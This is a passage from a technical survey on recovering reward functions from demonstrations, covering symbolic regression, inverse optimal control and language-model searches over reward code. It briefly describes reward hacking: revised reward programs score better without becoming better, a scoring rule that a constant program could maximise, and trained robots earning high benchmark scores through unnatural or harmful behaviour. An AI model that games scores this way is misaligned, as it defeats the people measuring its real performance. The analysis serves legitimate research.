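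In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) evolved reward functions for an agent in a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. After drinking, it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. A reward function's fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, averaged over environments with food and water in different corners.

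When the formulas could refer only to hunger and thirst, the evolved reward beat both a reward only for eating and the best reward from an earlier brute-force search. Adding the agent's coordinates improved the result slightly. Niekum also added up to four variables containing random numbers, which slowed evolution relatively little.

Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, concluded that searching for reward functions this way is most useful when environments vary or change over time, or when the agent has little time to learn. In notes on the paper in a genetic programming bibliography, W. Langdon describes the gain as slight in the unchanging environment and larger in the other cases.

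Niekum contrasts these evolved rewards with potential-based shaping, which preserves the optimal policy. An evolved reward instead defines a new problem that is easier to learn but has a closely related solution. In the gridworld, success is measured only by eating, yet a good evolved reward also takes account of thirst. The search therefore returns a useful training signal, which may differ from the objective that defines success. This is a serious drawback for IRL, where the goal is to recover that objective.

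Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, carried out a much larger benchmark test. Their system, LISR, maintains a population of 50 learners of two kinds:

- A *symbolic learner* has an expression tree that turns each observation into a reward, and trains a neural policy on this reward alone.
- An *evolutionary learner* is a neural policy that improves through selection and random changes to its weights, without any reward for individual steps.

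Both kinds add their experience to a shared store, and each tree assigns its own rewards to the stored steps. A tree has at most three layers of operators, drawn from a library of 17 that includes arithmetic, trigonometric functions, comparisons and a gate that works like an if-statement. LISR changes the trees through mutation and crossover and does not fit constants separately. After each generation, it ranks the learners by the total reward they receive from the environment over an episode and keeps the trees of the best ones.

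On four MuJoCo tasks (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Swimmer), a population of only symbolic learners failed to find effective policies, even with 150 million frames of experience. The mixed population clearly beat evolutionary learners alone on every task except Swimmer. Symbolic learners alone did reach the maximum score in two games, PixelCopter (steering a helicopter through gaps) and Catcher (catching falling objects). Both games have only a few state variables, and one evolved PixelCopter reward has just 22 operations.

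Sheikh and colleagues treat the mixed population's better performance as evidence that the discovered rewards help. But the best policy in a mixed population may come from an evolutionary learner that never used a formula, and the symbolic learners may have helped mainly by adding varied experience to the shared store. The runs with only symbolic learners test the formulas more directly, and they succeeded on the two simple games but failed on robot control.

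The study is less informative about inferring rewards. Its search selected trees by the environment's return and used no expert demonstrations, although Sheikh and colleagues write that they discovered rewards "completely from observational data". An IRL version would instead have to compare each trained learner's runs with expert demonstrations, and the search would lose the return, its only signal of whether a formula was working.

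Symbolic search for reward formulas would also still require a lot of computation. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of discovering new learning algorithms and left out direct symbolic search because of the computation it requires. One well-known search of this kind, for a method of training neural networks, evaluated 30,000 programs in a single run. In reinforcement learning, each evaluation usually also needs a simulation. Graphics processors help little because they work best when every candidate performs the same sequence of operations, and every formula has a different one.

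One response is to make fewer, better-informed changes. In *RF-Agent* (2026), a language model performs the crossover by reading several reward functions with their training results and combining the components that did well. This system also optimizes task score and doesn't use demonstrations to judge its candidates.

### Fitting a formula to a neural reward

A cheaper approach is to run IRL once with a neural network and use the network's outputs as the missing $y$ values. Checking a formula against stored numbers requires no simulation. Tan and colleagues provide software for this procedure, called symbolic distillation, which works on any part of a neural network. For a reward, the steps would be:

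1. Train a neural reward on the demonstrations.
2. Feed it a set of states and record its outputs.
3. Run symbolic regression on the recorded pairs.
4. Choose a formula from the trade-off curve.
5. Train an agent on the formula and compare its behaviour with the demonstrations.

Zhou and Li's symbolic reward machines come closest to this, but there only the numbers were left to fit.

The weak point is that the formula can only be as good as the network's reward. Suppose that an agent on a line has the ground-truth reward $-x^2$, so it wants to stay near zero. During training, the neural reward has absorbed shaping with the potential $\Phi(x) = x$ and a discount factor of 0.9. It then computes

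$$\hat r(x, x') = -x^2 + 0.9x' - x,$$

where $x'$ is the next position. Symbolic regression that succeeds perfectly returns exactly this formula, with an error of zero.

| Move | Ground-truth reward | Recovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| from 2 to 1 | −4 | −5.1 |
| from 2 to 3 | −4 | −3.3 |

The rewards for single steps make it seem that the agent prefers moving away from zero. Over a long run, however, the extra terms cancel, and every route that starts at 2 and stays within bounds loses the same 2 points, so the best policy is unchanged. The formula accurately copies a network output that looks wrong, and no measure of fit to the network can reveal this.

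A person could notice that $0.9x' - x$ has the form of a shaping term and remove it from the formula, but could not see the same term in a network's weights. However, the potential absorbed by a real network need not be as simple as $\Phi(x) = x$. An irregular potential would add many nodes to the formula, and the shorter formulas on the trade-off curve would capture it only in part.

The choice of states in step 2 can cause a different error. Suppose that the expert halves its distance from zero on every step, so that $x' = x/2$ throughout the demonstrations. On this data the network's reward equals

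$$-x^2 + 0.45x - x = -x^2 - 0.55x.$$

This formula also has an error of zero and needs only 5 nodes, compared with 9 for the full one, so it is the better choice on the trade-off curve. It is no longer a shaped version of the true reward, because its highest value is at $x = -0.275$. An agent trained on it would settle there instead of at zero. Only steps that the expert didn't take can distinguish the two formulas.

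Goldie and colleagues avoid such gaps by feeding their networks artificial inputs, which are more varied than those that arise in training. This is a problem for a neural reward, whose values are unreliable far from the trajectories it learned from. The learner's own trajectories are probably a reasonable compromise, because the reward network has trained on them and they include mistakes that the expert never made.

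Fu and colleagues deal with the shaping more directly by splitting the network. In this example, fitting the formula to the state-only part $g(s)$ would give $-x^2$ plus a constant, if training has separated the two parts properly.

### What affects the accuracy of the copy

Apart from such ambiguities, the formula may copy the network badly. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, attribute much of this problem to irregular networks, whose output changes sharply with small changes in the input. On Californian house-price data, their ordinary network was about 55 times as steep on average as a formula fitted directly to the data. The network was also more accurate, explaining 77% of the variation in prices, compared with 43% for the formula.

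They therefore trained smoother networks by adding a penalty for steepness, and distilled those into formulas. Over 20 datasets with 50 trials each, a penalty on steepness at the data points raised the formulas' $R^2$, the share of variation they explain, by 0.053 on average, and a penalty that limits steepness everywhere raised it by 0.036. The gains were consistent but modest, and smoothing can make the network itself less accurate. At one medium setting, the house-price network's $R^2$ fell from 0.77 to 0.56.

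Smoothing probably suits rewards that change gradually, such as a reward for staying close to a position, better than rewards with sharp jumps. If the reward is 1 on a goal tile and 0 on the next tile, a penalty on steepness would push the network to blur the jump.

Dividing the problem into parts sometimes helps more. Tan and colleagues trained networks on the movements of interacting particles and gave the force between two particles its own sub-network. Distilling that sub-network into a formula recovered the correct law for all four kinds of force they tried, whereas regression on the raw data failed. If a quantity depends on two unknown functions, each with $N$ candidates, a joint search covers $N^2$ combinations, but two separate searches cover only $2N$ candidates. The same argument supports distilling Fu and colleagues' two sub-networks separately.

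Tan and colleagues also recovered exact solutions, including the constants, for heat flow, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator from networks that had seen only ten data points. But those networks had the governing physical equation built into their training, and IRL rarely has such an equation to limit what a neural reward can learn.

Their experiment with the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos, is closer to IRL. The network received high-dimensional measurements and learned its own coordinates for the few dimensions that mattered. The distilled formulas differed from the true equations, partly because these coordinates were arbitrary, but they predicted 200 new trajectories better than the network did. Reward shaping is arbitrary in a similar way, since a formula can predict well even if its variables only reflect how training happened to go.

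Sometimes there may be no single formula to find. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vafa and others in which transformers predicted planetary orbits accurately. Symbolic regression on those predictions, however, gave different force laws for different samples, and none was Newton's.

Goldie and colleagues found that distillation into formulas works poorly for networks with many inputs and for those that carry a memory from step to step. Their networks served as learning algorithms, but a neural reward that has to keep track of whether the agent picked up a key would also need a memory. They also found that the lowest-error formula consistently gave better results in reinforcement learning than the one PySR selects to balance error and length. The most readable formula may therefore be a poor choice for training an agent.

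### Solving for the objective and the behaviour together

Control engineers call the problem *inverse optimal control* and usually infer a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise. They tend to have equations of motion, so they can compute the best behaviour for a given cost without training an agent by trial and error.

Banga and Sager (2024), in *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology*, propose to treat everything unknown about the objective as part of one optimisation problem:

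$$\min_{\phi,\,\mathcal{Y},\,y^*} D(y^*, \eta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \phi(y).$$

Here $\eta$ is the observed behaviour, $\phi$ is the cost, and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of behaviours the system can produce. The inner problem finds the best behaviour $y^*$ under a candidate cost. The outer problem searches for the cost and limits that minimize the distance $D$ between $y^*$ and $\eta$. This requires no reward values because $D$ compares two trajectories.

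A car has to drive from A to B and stop there. If the only cost is time, a simple model gives full acceleration to the midpoint and full braking after it. If the observed driver was gentler, the outer search would have to change the cost, perhaps by adding energy use, or tighten the limits on acceleration. If researchers can list the possible costs in advance, the search only has to find their weights. Otherwise, Banga and Sager suggest symbolic regression or a neural network. They would also let the objective change during a recording, as when a lion goes from resting to stalking to chasing.

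This remains a proposal. Banga and Sager state that no numerical solver exists for the general problem and that even small nonlinear cases are unsolved. They also give an example with no unique answer. In a model of a chain of chemical reactions in a cell, the enzyme schedule that finishes soonest also uses the least enzyme, so observing that schedule cannot show whether the cell is minimising time or enzyme use.

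A restricted version does work. Rouot and Lasserre (2017), in *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization*, assume that the cost $L$ is a polynomial and search for it together with a second polynomial $V(t,x)$, which approximates the lowest possible cost from state $x$ at time $t$ onwards. If $f(x,u)$ gives the motion that results from control $u$, the two must satisfy

$$L(x,u) + \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \nabla_x V \cdot f(x,u) \;\ge\; 0,$$

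with equality, or nearly so, along the demonstrations. In words, no action can reduce the remaining cost by more than the action itself costs, and the demonstrated actions break even. Existing solvers can find the coefficients of $L$ and $V$ together, without solving a new control problem for each candidate.

In one test, the hidden cost function was $2x_1^2 + 0.5x_1x_2 + x_2^2 + u^2$. The data were 500 random states, each paired with its optimal control.

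| Terms allowed in $L$ | Degree of $V$ | Remaining error | Cost found |
|---|---|---|---|
| state and control | 4 | 0.07 | $0.78x_1^2 + 0.82x_1x_2 + 2.11x_2^2 + 1.12u^2$ |
| state only | 10 | 0.31 | $2.67x_1^2 - 2.31x_1x_2 + 1.33x_2^2$ |
| state and control | 10 | 0.0000045 | the hidden cost |

A large remaining error suggests that the library lacks a term or that $V$ is too simple. A small error is weaker evidence that the recovered cost is correct. In another test, an agent inside a disc had to reach the edge as quickly as possible, so its cost was time. The optimal behaviour is to head straight outwards at full speed, but the same behaviour is optimal if the cost per unit time increases with distance from the centre. With the same terms allowed in $L$, the method returned roughly the distance from the centre when $V$ had degree 2, and the squared distance when $V$ had degree 12.

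Allowing fourth powers of the control produced a worse answer, $(1 - u_1^2 - u_2^2)^2$. This cost is zero whenever the agent moves at full speed, in any direction, so it fits every demonstration perfectly but contains no information about the edge. Rouot and Lasserre say it has no physical meaning. The maximum-entropy likelihood would give it a poor score, because all full-speed routes are equally likely under this cost. Rouot and Lasserre's condition requires only that the demonstrated behaviour be optimal, and their rule against an all-zero cost doesn't exclude a cost that is zero only on the demonstrated actions.

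These tests used exact, computed controls, and the method could handle only about six or seven variables. Recent work on data recorded from animals uses simpler formulas. *Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons* (2026) assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of known functions and infers only the weights.

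## Searching free-form reward code with a language model

Genetic programming changes a formula at random and keeps the change if the score improves. A language model can instead read a program, look at the states the program gets wrong and rewrite the part at fault. It can also write loops, helper functions and code that parses text, so nobody has to choose a library of operators in advance.

Sapora and colleagues built GRACE (Generating Rewards As Code) at Apple to infer rewards by searching free-form code with a language model. They released it in October 2025, revised it in January 2026 and tested it on BabyAI, MuJoCo and Android phone tasks.

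### How GRACE works

GRACE starts with demonstrations and negative trajectories from a random or untrained agent. In the first phase, the language model reads a sample of the demonstrations and writes an initial set of Python programs meant to give expert states high values and negative states low ones. Optionally, the model first identifies the demonstrated states that complete the task, and GRACE moves the other demonstrated states to the negatives.

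The second phase is an evolutionary search of up to 100 generations. GRACE draws a parent program at random, favouring the fitter ones. It gives the model the parent's code, a sample of the states that the code scored incorrectly, and the value the code assigned to each. The model returns a corrected program, and GRACE keeps the best 20 of the old and new programs. A program may also contain a debugging function, whose printed output is included in the next prompt.

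In the third phase, an agent trains on the best program for a limited number of steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agent's runs are added to the negative examples, and the search resumes. Sapora and colleagues skipped this phase on BabyAI and Android because they found it unnecessary. On MuJoCo they ran it ten times and changed the program only if it scored badly on the new runs. A correct program can still be changed under this rule, because its score falls once a skilled learner's runs count as negatives.

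One BabyAI search shows the kind of change the model makes. An early program gave a reward of 100 if the agent was within one cell of the target object, or if the object had vanished from the grid, which the code treated as a pickup. A later version requires the agent to face the object. In simplified form:

```python
def reward(state, instruction):
    target = parse(instruction)              # e.g. "the red ball"
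    if not visible(target, state):
        return 0.0
    if cell_in_front_of_agent(state) == target:
        return 100.0
    d = distance_to_nearest(target, state)
    return 1.0 / (1.0 + d)
```

An untrained agent that wandered past the ball without facing it would have exposed the earlier mistake. The last line adds a small reward for getting closer, which guides a learner before it first succeeds.

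### The stated fitness and the reported one

GRACE's stated fitness $f(r)$ is the discriminator score from the section on scoring, which is the mean of $\log D$ over expert states plus the mean of $\log(1 - D)$ over negative states. As noted there, the reported fitness of 1.0 must instead be a ranking accuracy. The two measures can differ widely, as the BabyAI program above shows. It never gives a negative reward. If an untrained agent chooses each of seven actions with probability 1/7, a negative state with a reward of 0 has $D = 1/(1 + 1/7) = 7/8$. Its $\log(1 - D)$ is then $\log(1/8)$, about −2.08, and a higher reward would make it lower still. The program therefore cannot score above −2.08 on the stated formula, even if it ranks every expert state above every negative one and so has an accuracy of 1.

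The choice of $f$ also affects the search. GRACE picks parent programs with probability proportional to $e^{f(r)}$. If $f$ is an accuracy between 0 and 1, a perfect program is only 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as one that gets every pair wrong. Selection would then come mostly from discarding all but the best 20 programs.

### Results on BabyAI

Sapora and colleagues used 20 BabyAI levels, including three they designed. For each level, an optimal scripted bot produced about 500 demonstrations, and an untrained agent produced about 500 negative trajectories. The search used at most 16 trajectories per level, and the rest formed the test set. With eight demonstrations per level, the programs reached a test accuracy of 1.0 on all 20 levels. A single program for many levels, which took the instruction as an extra input, also reached 1.0 in fewer than 100 generations.

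They then trained agents on the programs for ten million steps. For comparison, they trained the same kind of agent on the ground-truth reward and on a neural reward that GAIL learned from 2,000 demonstrations per level. With only eight demonstrations, GAIL's success rate was close to zero on most levels.

| Level | Ground-truth reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
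| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| PickupLoc | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Open | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One agent for many levels | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE beat GAIL on 16 of the 20 levels and tied on the other four. It beat the ground-truth reward on seven levels, tied on nine and lost on four. The average success rates over the 20 levels were 0.71 for GRACE, 0.68 for the ground-truth reward and 0.47 for GAIL.

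An inferred reward can beat the true one because BabyAI's own reward arrives only at the end of a successful run, while GRACE's programs can also reward progress. Early programs often did not reward progress. On OpenTwoDoors, agents trained on a first-generation program got stuck partway, but they learned the task quickly after the model added intermediate rewards.

The comparison with GAIL is less even than the numbers of demonstrations suggest, because the two methods used different inputs. GRACE's programs read exact codes for each grid cell's object, colour and state, while the GAIL reward was a small vision-language model that took images of the grid as input. This difference may explain part of the gap, and a neural reward trained on the same codes would have been a fairer comparison.

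### Results on robot control

MuJoCo states contain no such codes, only numbers for joint angles and speeds. To help the language model compare expert and negative states, GRACE's debugging function computes the mean, spread and percentiles of each number in both groups, and how strongly the groups differ. Sapora and colleagues ran the search with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-30B, using about 2,000 model calls per task. The table gives average returns under the ground-truth reward.

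| Task | Trained on ground truth | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3 | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 | Adversarial IRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2106 | 1902 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2229 | 790 | 1982 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 6085 | 3871 | 5521 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 5921 | 4772 | 6521 | 6512 |

GRACE did better than GAIL with 10 demonstrations on every task. Its results against methods with 200 demonstrations were mixed. On Hopper, its lead was no larger than the variation between training runs. On Walker, adversarial IRL scored slightly higher than the GPT-4o version of GRACE, but GRACE's results varied by about 600 points, too much to rank the methods reliably. On Humanoid, both neural methods beat both versions of GRACE by about 600 points or more.

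Sapora and colleagues write that GRACE consistently matches or outperforms the baselines on all tasks, but it does not do so on Humanoid. They suspect that the language model cannot reason well about the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid body. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better. The open-weight model did at least as well as GPT-4o on three of the four tasks, so the method doesn't depend on one company's model.

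### Results on Android phones

For the phone tasks, Sapora and colleagues took recordings of people using the Clock app from a public dataset: 12 of setting a timer, 8 of pausing a stopwatch and 8 of running one. About 800 recordings from other apps served as negative examples. The language model was given both screenshots and a structured text description of each screen, but the reward programs read only the text.

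A single program for all three tasks reached an accuracy of 1.0. The test set held a fifth of the recordings, or only about six demonstrations. To train agents, the researchers evolved a separate program for each task and used a simulated phone. They report one success curve averaged over the three tasks, so readers can't tell whether any program worked worse than the others.

### Reuse of code

A program that has to cover many tasks can share parts between them. In the search for a single BabyAI program, the language model wrote many new functions and classes in the early generations. After generation 10, it wrote far fewer and mostly reused existing ones. For finding the agent's position, it reused the same function at least five times. After reorganising the code around generation 30, it relied heavily on a class for summarising goals.

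Sapora and colleagues prompt the model to write utility functions that later rewards can share and to reuse existing ones where possible, although they describe this library as emerging naturally. Their result usefully shows that the model can follow those instructions over dozens of rewrites, but a search without those instructions might not produce a library.

### What the model is told

Sapora and colleagues aim to recover rewards without any task description, and they state that they gave the model neither a description nor the source code of the environments in their experiments. Their prompt templates have slots for both, which they presumably left empty. However, in the BabyAI experiments they did give the model a good deal of information besides the agent's behaviour.

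BabyAI ends a run when the agent succeeds, and only the last state of each demonstration counted as a positive example, so every positive was a state in which the agent had just completed the task. These examples are close to success labels. Recognising a finished task is easier than the usual IRL problem of explaining a whole course of behaviour. GAIL had the same advantage. Last states also don't show how the agent got there, which may be one reason programs for OpenTwoDoors often ignored the order of the doors.

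The instruction was a second source of information. The program that covers many levels receives it as text and looks up the object and colour it mentions. Given "the red ball" and a set of success states, the model mainly has to translate a sentence into a test on the grid. The prompts also describe the demonstrations as trajectories with marked goal states. A separate prompt for finding those states includes a direction to study the agent's instruction.

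The MuJoCo tasks have no instruction and no final success state, so there GRACE comes closer to inferring a reward from behaviour alone.

### Ranking reward code without a simulator

GRACE's third phase needs an environment in which an agent can practise. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, wanted reward code for cases without one. They assume one expert trajectory and a fixed collection of other recorded runs of unknown quality. Their method has five steps:

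1. GPT-4o writes five reward functions from a description of the task's objective and of every state and action variable.
2. PROF makes 10,000 noisy copies of the expert trajectory by adding small random errors to its observations and actions.
3. It gives each reward function a *dominance score*, which measures how consistently the expert comes out ahead of the other runs and the noisy copies.
4. The language model compares the functions with the highest and lowest scores, works out why one is better and suggests improvements. It then writes five revised functions.
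5. After one or two rounds of revision, the function with the highest score assigns a reward to every recorded step, and an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on the result.

If $\lambda$ is the expert's return plus a tolerance of 1% of its size, the dominance score is

$$S = \tfrac12\big(\text{share of recorded runs with } R \le \lambda \;+\; \text{share of noisy copies with } R < \lambda\big).$$

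A function under which 90% of the recorded runs and 70% of the noisy copies fall below the threshold therefore scores 0.8.

The tolerance allows for other good runs in the collection, but it also lets useless programs score well. Suppose every run lasts 1,000 steps and a program gives one point per step whatever the robot does. The expert's run and every other run then earn 1,000, and $\lambda$ is 1,010. Because the other runs all earn less than $\lambda$, the program gets a perfect score of 1. The score doesn't rule out such a program, but GPT-4o is unlikely to write one after reading the task description.

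The trajectories also have limited influence on the code. With one round of revision, they determine which two of the first five functions the model compares and which of the ten functions is selected, giving $20 \times 10 = 200$ combinations. Everything else in the final program comes from the description and the language model. Tayal and colleagues accordingly group PROF with Eureka and other systems that turn verbal descriptions into reward code.

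Sun and colleagues tested PROF on D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs, after removing the rewards. They used the run with the highest true return as the expert trajectory. This way of choosing it requires the true reward. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Source of the rewards | Robot locomotion, average of 9 datasets | Ant in a maze, average of 6 datasets |
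|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 76.9 | 63.0 |
| OTR | 75.1 | 64.0 |
| SEABO | 79.3 | 66.8 |
| PROF | 80.5 | 68.2 |

OTR and SEABO are earlier methods that use no language model and reward steps for resembling the expert's. PROF beats SEABO by between one and two points on average, but the difference varies between datasets. On one Hopper dataset, PROF scored 65.9 and SEABO scored 80.9. Sun and colleagues suggest that copying the expert worked better there because the dataset contained too few kinds of successful run. PROF's lead was much larger on tasks with a robotic hand, where it improved on the ground-truth reward by 102%, compared with 52% for SEABO. Sun and colleagues ran each reward search only once, so the reported variation includes differences between policy training runs but not between searches.

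Performance peaked after one round of revision on locomotion and after two on the harder tasks, then fell. Sun and colleagues attribute the fall to limited information and to reward hacking, in which revised programs score better without becoming better rewards. The constant program above is an extreme example of what the score would allow.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also combines a language model with demonstrations, but it searches for a general function that converts a discriminator's output into a reward. The language model combines pairs of these functions into new ones, and the search keeps those under which an agent's behaviour best matches the expert's. The experiments use 10 demonstrations per task. The resulting code is a rule for training imitators and doesn't show what the expert wants in a particular task, which remains encoded in the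 neural discriminator.

### Successors that learn from scores and judgements

Most later searches for reward code don't use an expert's trajectories. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, reimplements 14 methods in a common framework, and none of them infers a reward from expert demonstrations. Most rank reward programs by the benchmark score of agents trained on them, and others rely on people or on models that watch videos of the agents.

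*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) introduces LIMEN, a system that evolves a reward program together with a program that selects what the agent observes. LIMEN starts from a task description and keeps programs that lead to a high success rate. On two new gridworld tasks of medium and high difficulty, evolving both programs gave success rates of 99% and 85%, while evolving only the reward gave 19% and 1%. A good reward program may therefore look useless if the agent cannot extract what it needs from its observations. This is another reason to be careful when judging inferred reward code by a trained agent's success.

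Three other 2026 systems vary how the language model proposes changes. *$R^2E$* (2026) gives several copies of the model different roles, and *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) replaces the fixed rules for choosing and changing programs with an agent. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for robot navigation from a task specification and a simple starting reward. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) applies a similar search to a racing game. It generates ten programs per round, trains agents on the five that pass a check against trajectories, and collects feedback from a person or a language model.

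*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) gives its language model less information than any other method does. The model receives only the variables the agent can observe and the actions it can take, with no demonstrations, task description or scores. It writes ten reward programs, each from the viewpoint of a different invented persona, and an agent trains on each. A vision-language model then compares videos of two agents at a time and decides which did better. The comparisons follow a Swiss tournament, which pairs candidates with similar records. The language model drops the worst programs and rewrites others using ideas from the winners.

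Three of the four test environments were gridworlds with keys, locked doors and hidden dangers, and the fourth had a robot arm that had to find a covered button. When important objects stayed hidden until the agent uncovered them, WATERFALL outperformed several earlier systems, including Eureka, which had a description of the goal and the true success score. The video judge picked the more successful agent in 169 of 180 comparisons. The system marked a task as solved 11 times, and 10 of the 11 reward programs passed a later check, which required most agents trained on a program to succeed at least half the time.

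| Work | What decides between programs | Learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Sapora and colleagues | Expert states against negative states | Trajectories |
| Sun and colleagues | One expert run against recorded runs and noisy copies | Trajectories, plus a task description |
| *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* | How closely a trained agent matches demonstrations | Trajectories |
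| Jaswal and colleagues | Success rate of trained agents | Returns |
| *Beyond Scripted Search* | Scores of trained agents | Returns |
| *$R^2E$* | Feedback from the environment | Returns |
| *EvoNav* | Navigation metrics | Returns |
| *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* | Feedback on trained agents | Judgements by people or models |
| Triantafyllidis and colleagues | Videos of trained agents | Judgements by a model |

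"Returns" here means any score the environment or benchmark gives a trained agent. It leaves out most of how the agent does the task. In the Bird's-Eye study, 9 of 67 trained humanoid policies earned at least 75% of the available score for walking or crawling, and the two raters found all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned about as much by hopping backwards and by rocking in place. A robot meant to scratch a patient's arm scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Careful human demonstrations would contain none of this behaviour, so a method that ranks the demonstrations above an agent's own runs has at least some evidence against the behaviour.

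### How much comes from prior knowledge

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about BabyAI and MuJoCo, very likely including their source code. A model that recognises the environment could write a suitable reward with little help from the demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues credit the model's prior knowledge with making eight demonstrations enough, and IRL always needs some prior. In a search like GRACE, the prior is implicit in how likely the model is to write each program, and the search cannot find a program that the model never writes.

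Experiments without demonstrations give an idea of how much the language model's prior can contribute by itself. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measures the distance between generated rewards and the benchmarks' own, which the language model did not receive. It uses the EPIC distance, which ignores potential-based shaping. EPIC is 0 for rewards with the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On ten robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods tested had a distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four MuJoCo tasks, distances were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

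The rewards were already nearly this close to the benchmarks' own after the first round. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, and rose in 10. Feedback improved the trained agents without bringing the rewards closer to the benchmarks' own. The study notes that the models may have learned about the tasks in training, since the benchmarks are public. A task description may also make a sensible reward obvious to a model that has never seen the benchmark. In either case, demonstrations of these tasks would have added little if the model had known what the task was.

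WATERFALL also removes the description. In one environment adapted from MiniGrid, Triantafyllidis and colleagues deleted the sentence that states the mission, though the agent still had to find a key, carry it to the right locked room and reach a chest. They also randomised layouts and changed the original environments to make memorised solutions less useful. The system still succeeded, which suggests that knowing how such puzzles usually work helps a lot in guessing their goals. They acknowledge that the model's judgements depend on its earlier training, and that the same behaviour can fit several objectives.

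GRACE's results provide some evidence that its model did more than recite from memory. An early BabyAI program gave yellow the same colour code as purple, and the search corrected it after running the code on recorded states. A model that had remembered the environment's colour table would not have made this mistake. On MuJoCo, the Hopper program refers to its inputs only by number, so it would have been hard for the model to apply a memory of the published Hopper reward.

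The three new levels were meant to test this directly, since no public code for them existed. The agent has to open the door that matches a key's colour in OpenMatchingDoor, put an object between two others in PlaceBetween, and swap two balls between rooms in SortColors. The programs' accuracy was 1.0 on these levels too, so the model could tell finished from unfinished tasks without having seen the level before. However, it still had the instructions, familiar objects and codes, and negative examples from an untrained agent that would rarely come close to finishing.

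The results from trained agents are less favourable to GRACE, though the evidence is limited. On the 17 public levels, GRACE's average success rate was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the ground-truth reward. On the three new levels, it was 0.15, compared with 0.29. The whole difference on the new levels comes from OpenMatchingDoor. Agents mostly failed on the other two even with the true reward, so those levels provide almost no evidence about the programs. The OpenMatchingDoor result is equally consistent with GRACE benefiting from familiar levels and with rewards for chains of inference being harder to write, and one level is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

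A better test would vary the information given to the model while keeping the behaviour the same. Researchers could shuffle the object codes, withhold the instruction, or run the search with the instruction and no demonstrations (Sapora and colleagues discuss no fewer than one). They could also demonstrate a goal that convention wouldn't suggest, such as picking up the key and then staying away from the door. If a search still recovered that reward, the information must have come from the trajectories.

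## How search cost grows with program length and environment complexity

The cost of a search over reward programs is roughly a product:

$$\text{total cost} \approx \text{candidates tried} \times \text{cost of scoring one}.$$

In Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues' lattice search, 172 formulas at about 0.4 seconds each account for 69 of the 95 seconds. Longer programs mean more candidates. A more complex environment can increase the number of candidates, because it gives a program more quantities to refer to, and the time per candidate, because it takes longer to solve or simulate.

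### How many formulas there are

Take formulas built only from operators with two inputs, such as addition and multiplication. With $b$ operators and $v$ variables to choose from, the number of formulas that contain exactly $k$ operators is

$$N(k) = C_k \, b^k \, v^{k+1}, \qquad C_k = \frac{1}{k+1}\binom{2k}{k}.$$

A formula with $k$ operators has $k+1$ places for variables, which gives $b^k$ choices of operators and $v^{k+1}$ choices of variables. $C_k$, the Catalan number, counts the ways to place the brackets. For $k = 2$ there are two, as in $(x + y) \cdot z$ and $x + (y \cdot z)$. With four operators and eight variables the counts are:

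| Operators in the formula | Ways to place brackets | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 256 |
| 2 | 2 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,310,720 |
| 4 | 14 | 117,440,512 |
| 5 | 42 | 11,274,289,152 |

The key-and-door formula from the Background section, $(D_t - D_{t-1}) \cdot \min(1, K_{t-1})$, has three operators, whereas a reward for the door alone, $D_t - D_{t-1}$, has one. If the constant 1 counts as one of the eight variables, adding the key condition enlarges the search from 256 formulas to 1.3 million.

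Each additional operator multiplies the count by 64 at first and by almost $4bv = 128$ in long formulas. Adding variables increases the count by a larger factor when formulas are longer. Going from 10 variables to 200 multiplies the number of three-operator formulas by $20^4$, or 160,000, and the number of five-operator formulas by 64 million.

The number of possible automata grows even faster. With $u$ states and $e$ kinds of event, there are $u^{ue}$ possible transition tables. The five tile colours in the recharging task (white, red, blue, brown and yellow) give 14 million tables with three states and 1.1 trillion with four. There are too many free-form programs of any useful length to list. A Python function of 100 tokens, each chosen from 50 options, has about $10^{170}$ possible versions, although most of them would not run.

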